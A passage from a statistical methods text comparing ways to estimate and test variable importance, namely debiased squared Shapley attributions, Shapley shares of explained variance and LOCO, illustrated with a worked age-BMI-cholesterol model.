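Here $\hat\psi(X,X')$ is the first person's attribution with the second as the reference point. The factor $\hat\gamma$ is the derivative of $|\phi|^p$, which is $2\hat\phi$ when $p=2$, so the second term corrects errors in the fitted attribution. The third term uses the second person's residual to correct errors in the regression function. The estimate averages this expression over all pairs of people, after fitting $\hat\phi$, $\hat\mu$, $\hat\gamma$ and $\hat\alpha$ on separate data.

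Suppose we know the regression function but have estimated B's attribution for age as 0.50 instead of 0.45. The squared value is then 0.25 instead of 0.2025, an error of 0.0475. The second term averages 2 × 0.50 × (0.45 − 0.50) = −0.05, which brings the value to 0.20. The remaining error is −0.0025, which is minus the square of the 0.05 error in the attribution. Since only squared errors remain, it is enough for the error in the attributions to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, along with similar conditions on the other fitted functions.

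The difficult part is the weights $\hat\alpha$, which depend on how common a person's combination of values is compared with how common it would be if the known and absent variables were independent. *Feature Importance* considers a similar correction for another measure and finds it impractical because the estimates are poor when predictors are strongly correlated.

For $p$ below 2, including the mean absolute attribution, the correction cannot be applied directly because $|\phi|$ has a kink at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta = 10$, an attribution of 0.45 stays at 0.45, while 0.05 becomes 0.023. To remove this distortion, $\beta$ has to grow with the sample size $n$, but if it grows too fast the kink returns. When attributions do not pile up near zero, $\beta$ has to grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ and slower than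 $\sqrt n$. The method allows the attribution to be exactly zero for some people, which is realistic.

### A variable with no effect

If the attribution is zero for everyone, the estimate's leading error term vanishes and the usual normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest keeping the estimated variance at or above a fixed positive constant. Their printed formula takes the smaller of the estimated variance and the constant, but it should take the larger. The interval is then valid but too wide, and its coverage approaches 100 per cent for a variable with no effect. With a constant of 1 and 1,000 people, the interval extends at least 0.062 either way, so one centred on BMI's 0.0425 would include zero. With a constant of 0.01, it extends at least 0.006 either way. Whitehouse and colleagues leave tests of whether a variable matters to future work.

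Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, explain the same difficulty with a simpler example. If we estimate the square of a mean by squaring the sample average, the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the mean is not zero, $1/n$ when it is zero, and in between when it is close to zero. They know of no interval that is valid in all three cases and short when the mean is zero, so they widen theirs by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. The joint test avoids this problem because it tests the coefficients themselves, whose estimates can fall on either side of zero.

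### Shares of predictive power

Another approach divides the model's predictive ability among the variables instead of averaging attributions. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define the value of a coalition as the best predictive performance achievable from its variables alone, measured for example by $R^2$. This extends the older division of $R^2$ from linear regression to models of any form. Exact calculation would require a separate model for every coalition, but they show that a random sample of coalitions is enough if its size grows in proportion to the number of people. Their intervals account for the error from sampling both people and coalitions.

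The test also has to be modified for variables with no importance. The modified version compares estimates from two separate parts of the data and tests whether the importance lies between zero and a small chosen value.

As in the older division of $R^2$, a variable with no effect of its own can receive a share of the importance because it is correlated with variables that do have an effect. In one simulation, such a variable had a correlation of 0.7 with a variable that influenced the outcome, and its true importance was 0.04. A test of whether its share is zero should therefore reject in a large enough sample, even though its coefficient in a correct regression would be zero.

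Williamson and Feng used hospital records to rank 37 variables by their share of the power to predict death in intensive care. The rankings from boosted trees and neural networks had a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 when variables were ranked by mean absolute SHAP values. The difference is plausible because shares of predictive power describe the population, while SHAP values describe a fitted model, and two models can predict equally well while using correlated variables differently. Williamson and Feng also write that valid inference for a single person appears "difficult, if not impossible" in their general setting. We can give intervals for A, B and C only because we assume the form of the regression.

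Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024), in *An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models*, divide the variance of the fitted predictions in models that are sums of curves. A variable's share is the covariance between its curve and the whole prediction, so calculating it requires no refitting. But their intervals treat the fitted curves as known, and a variable that matters can have a share of zero. For example, if two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.5 and the prediction is $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the share of $x_2$ is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

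They call a variable negligible if its share is below a cut-off, usually 1 per cent. They acknowledge that there is no automatic criterion for choosing the cut-off. In their simulation with 1,500 observations and 150 variables, a cut-off of 1 per cent selected exactly the four variables that mattered, but 5 per cent missed one or two of them.

### Is averaging over submodels the wrong target?

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that Shapley shares of predictive power depend on every submodel, even though most fit badly and nobody would use them. They also show that the shares can mislead when variables are correlated. Suppose that only one of $d$ standardised, perfectly correlated variables has an effect, with coefficient $\beta$. That variable's share is $\beta^2/d$, which is close to zero if $d$ is large.

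*Feature Importance* also considers the reverse case, where the first variable has no effect and each of the others has coefficient $\gamma$. The paper gives the first variable's share as $\gamma^2d^2$, which exceeds the total variance of $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$. Dividing the total equally among the $d$ variables gives $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$, which is still large for a variable with no effect.

LOCO, or "leave out covariates", measures how much worse the best prediction becomes without the variable. It also falls to zero when the variable is perfectly correlated with the others, so the paper recommends a variant that divides LOCO by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables cannot predict. In a linear model without interactions, this variant equals the variable's squared coefficient.

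The three measures below give different results for the worked model. All are in units of the variance of cholesterol, of which the model explains 0.26.

| Measure | Age | BMI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared marginal attribution | 0.133 | 0.043 | 0.175 |
| Shapley share of explained variance | 0.172 | 0.088 | 0.260 |
| Loss of explained variance without the variable (plain LOCO) | 0.234 | 0.150 | 0.384 |

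The objection to submodels applies to the second row but not to the first, because a marginal attribution uses one regression function throughout. Its coalitions are sets of known values, not separate models, so it doesn't matter how well a regression on age alone would fit. In a linear model without interactions, the mean squared attribution of a standardised variable is $\beta_j^2$ whatever the correlations, which is the value *Feature Importance* says a measure should have. This measure gives $\beta^2$ in the first problem case and zero in the second.

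When the model includes interactions, the mean squared attribution still depends somewhat on correlation. If the correlation between age and BMI rose from 0.25 to 0.6, the mean squared attribution of age would rise from 0.133 to 0.144. The measures in *Feature Importance* that remove the effect of correlation rely, as marginal attributions do, on predictions for combinations of values that rarely occur.

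The second row can also be defended. Williamson and Feng point out that if two variables carry the same information, leaving out either one does not make predictions worse, so LOCO gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives each an equal positive share. Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves called the matter "far from settled".

In the more recent *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) choose the measure according to the purpose. They regard LOCO as suitable for selecting variables, where shared information is redundant. To describe how correlated variables carry a predictive signal, they propose a measure that can credit each of two identical variables with the whole signal.

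A clinic deciding whether to stop measuring BMI should therefore look at the loss of 0.150, because age can partly stand in for BMI. The mean squared attribution of 0.043 instead measures how much the fitted regression relies on BMI.
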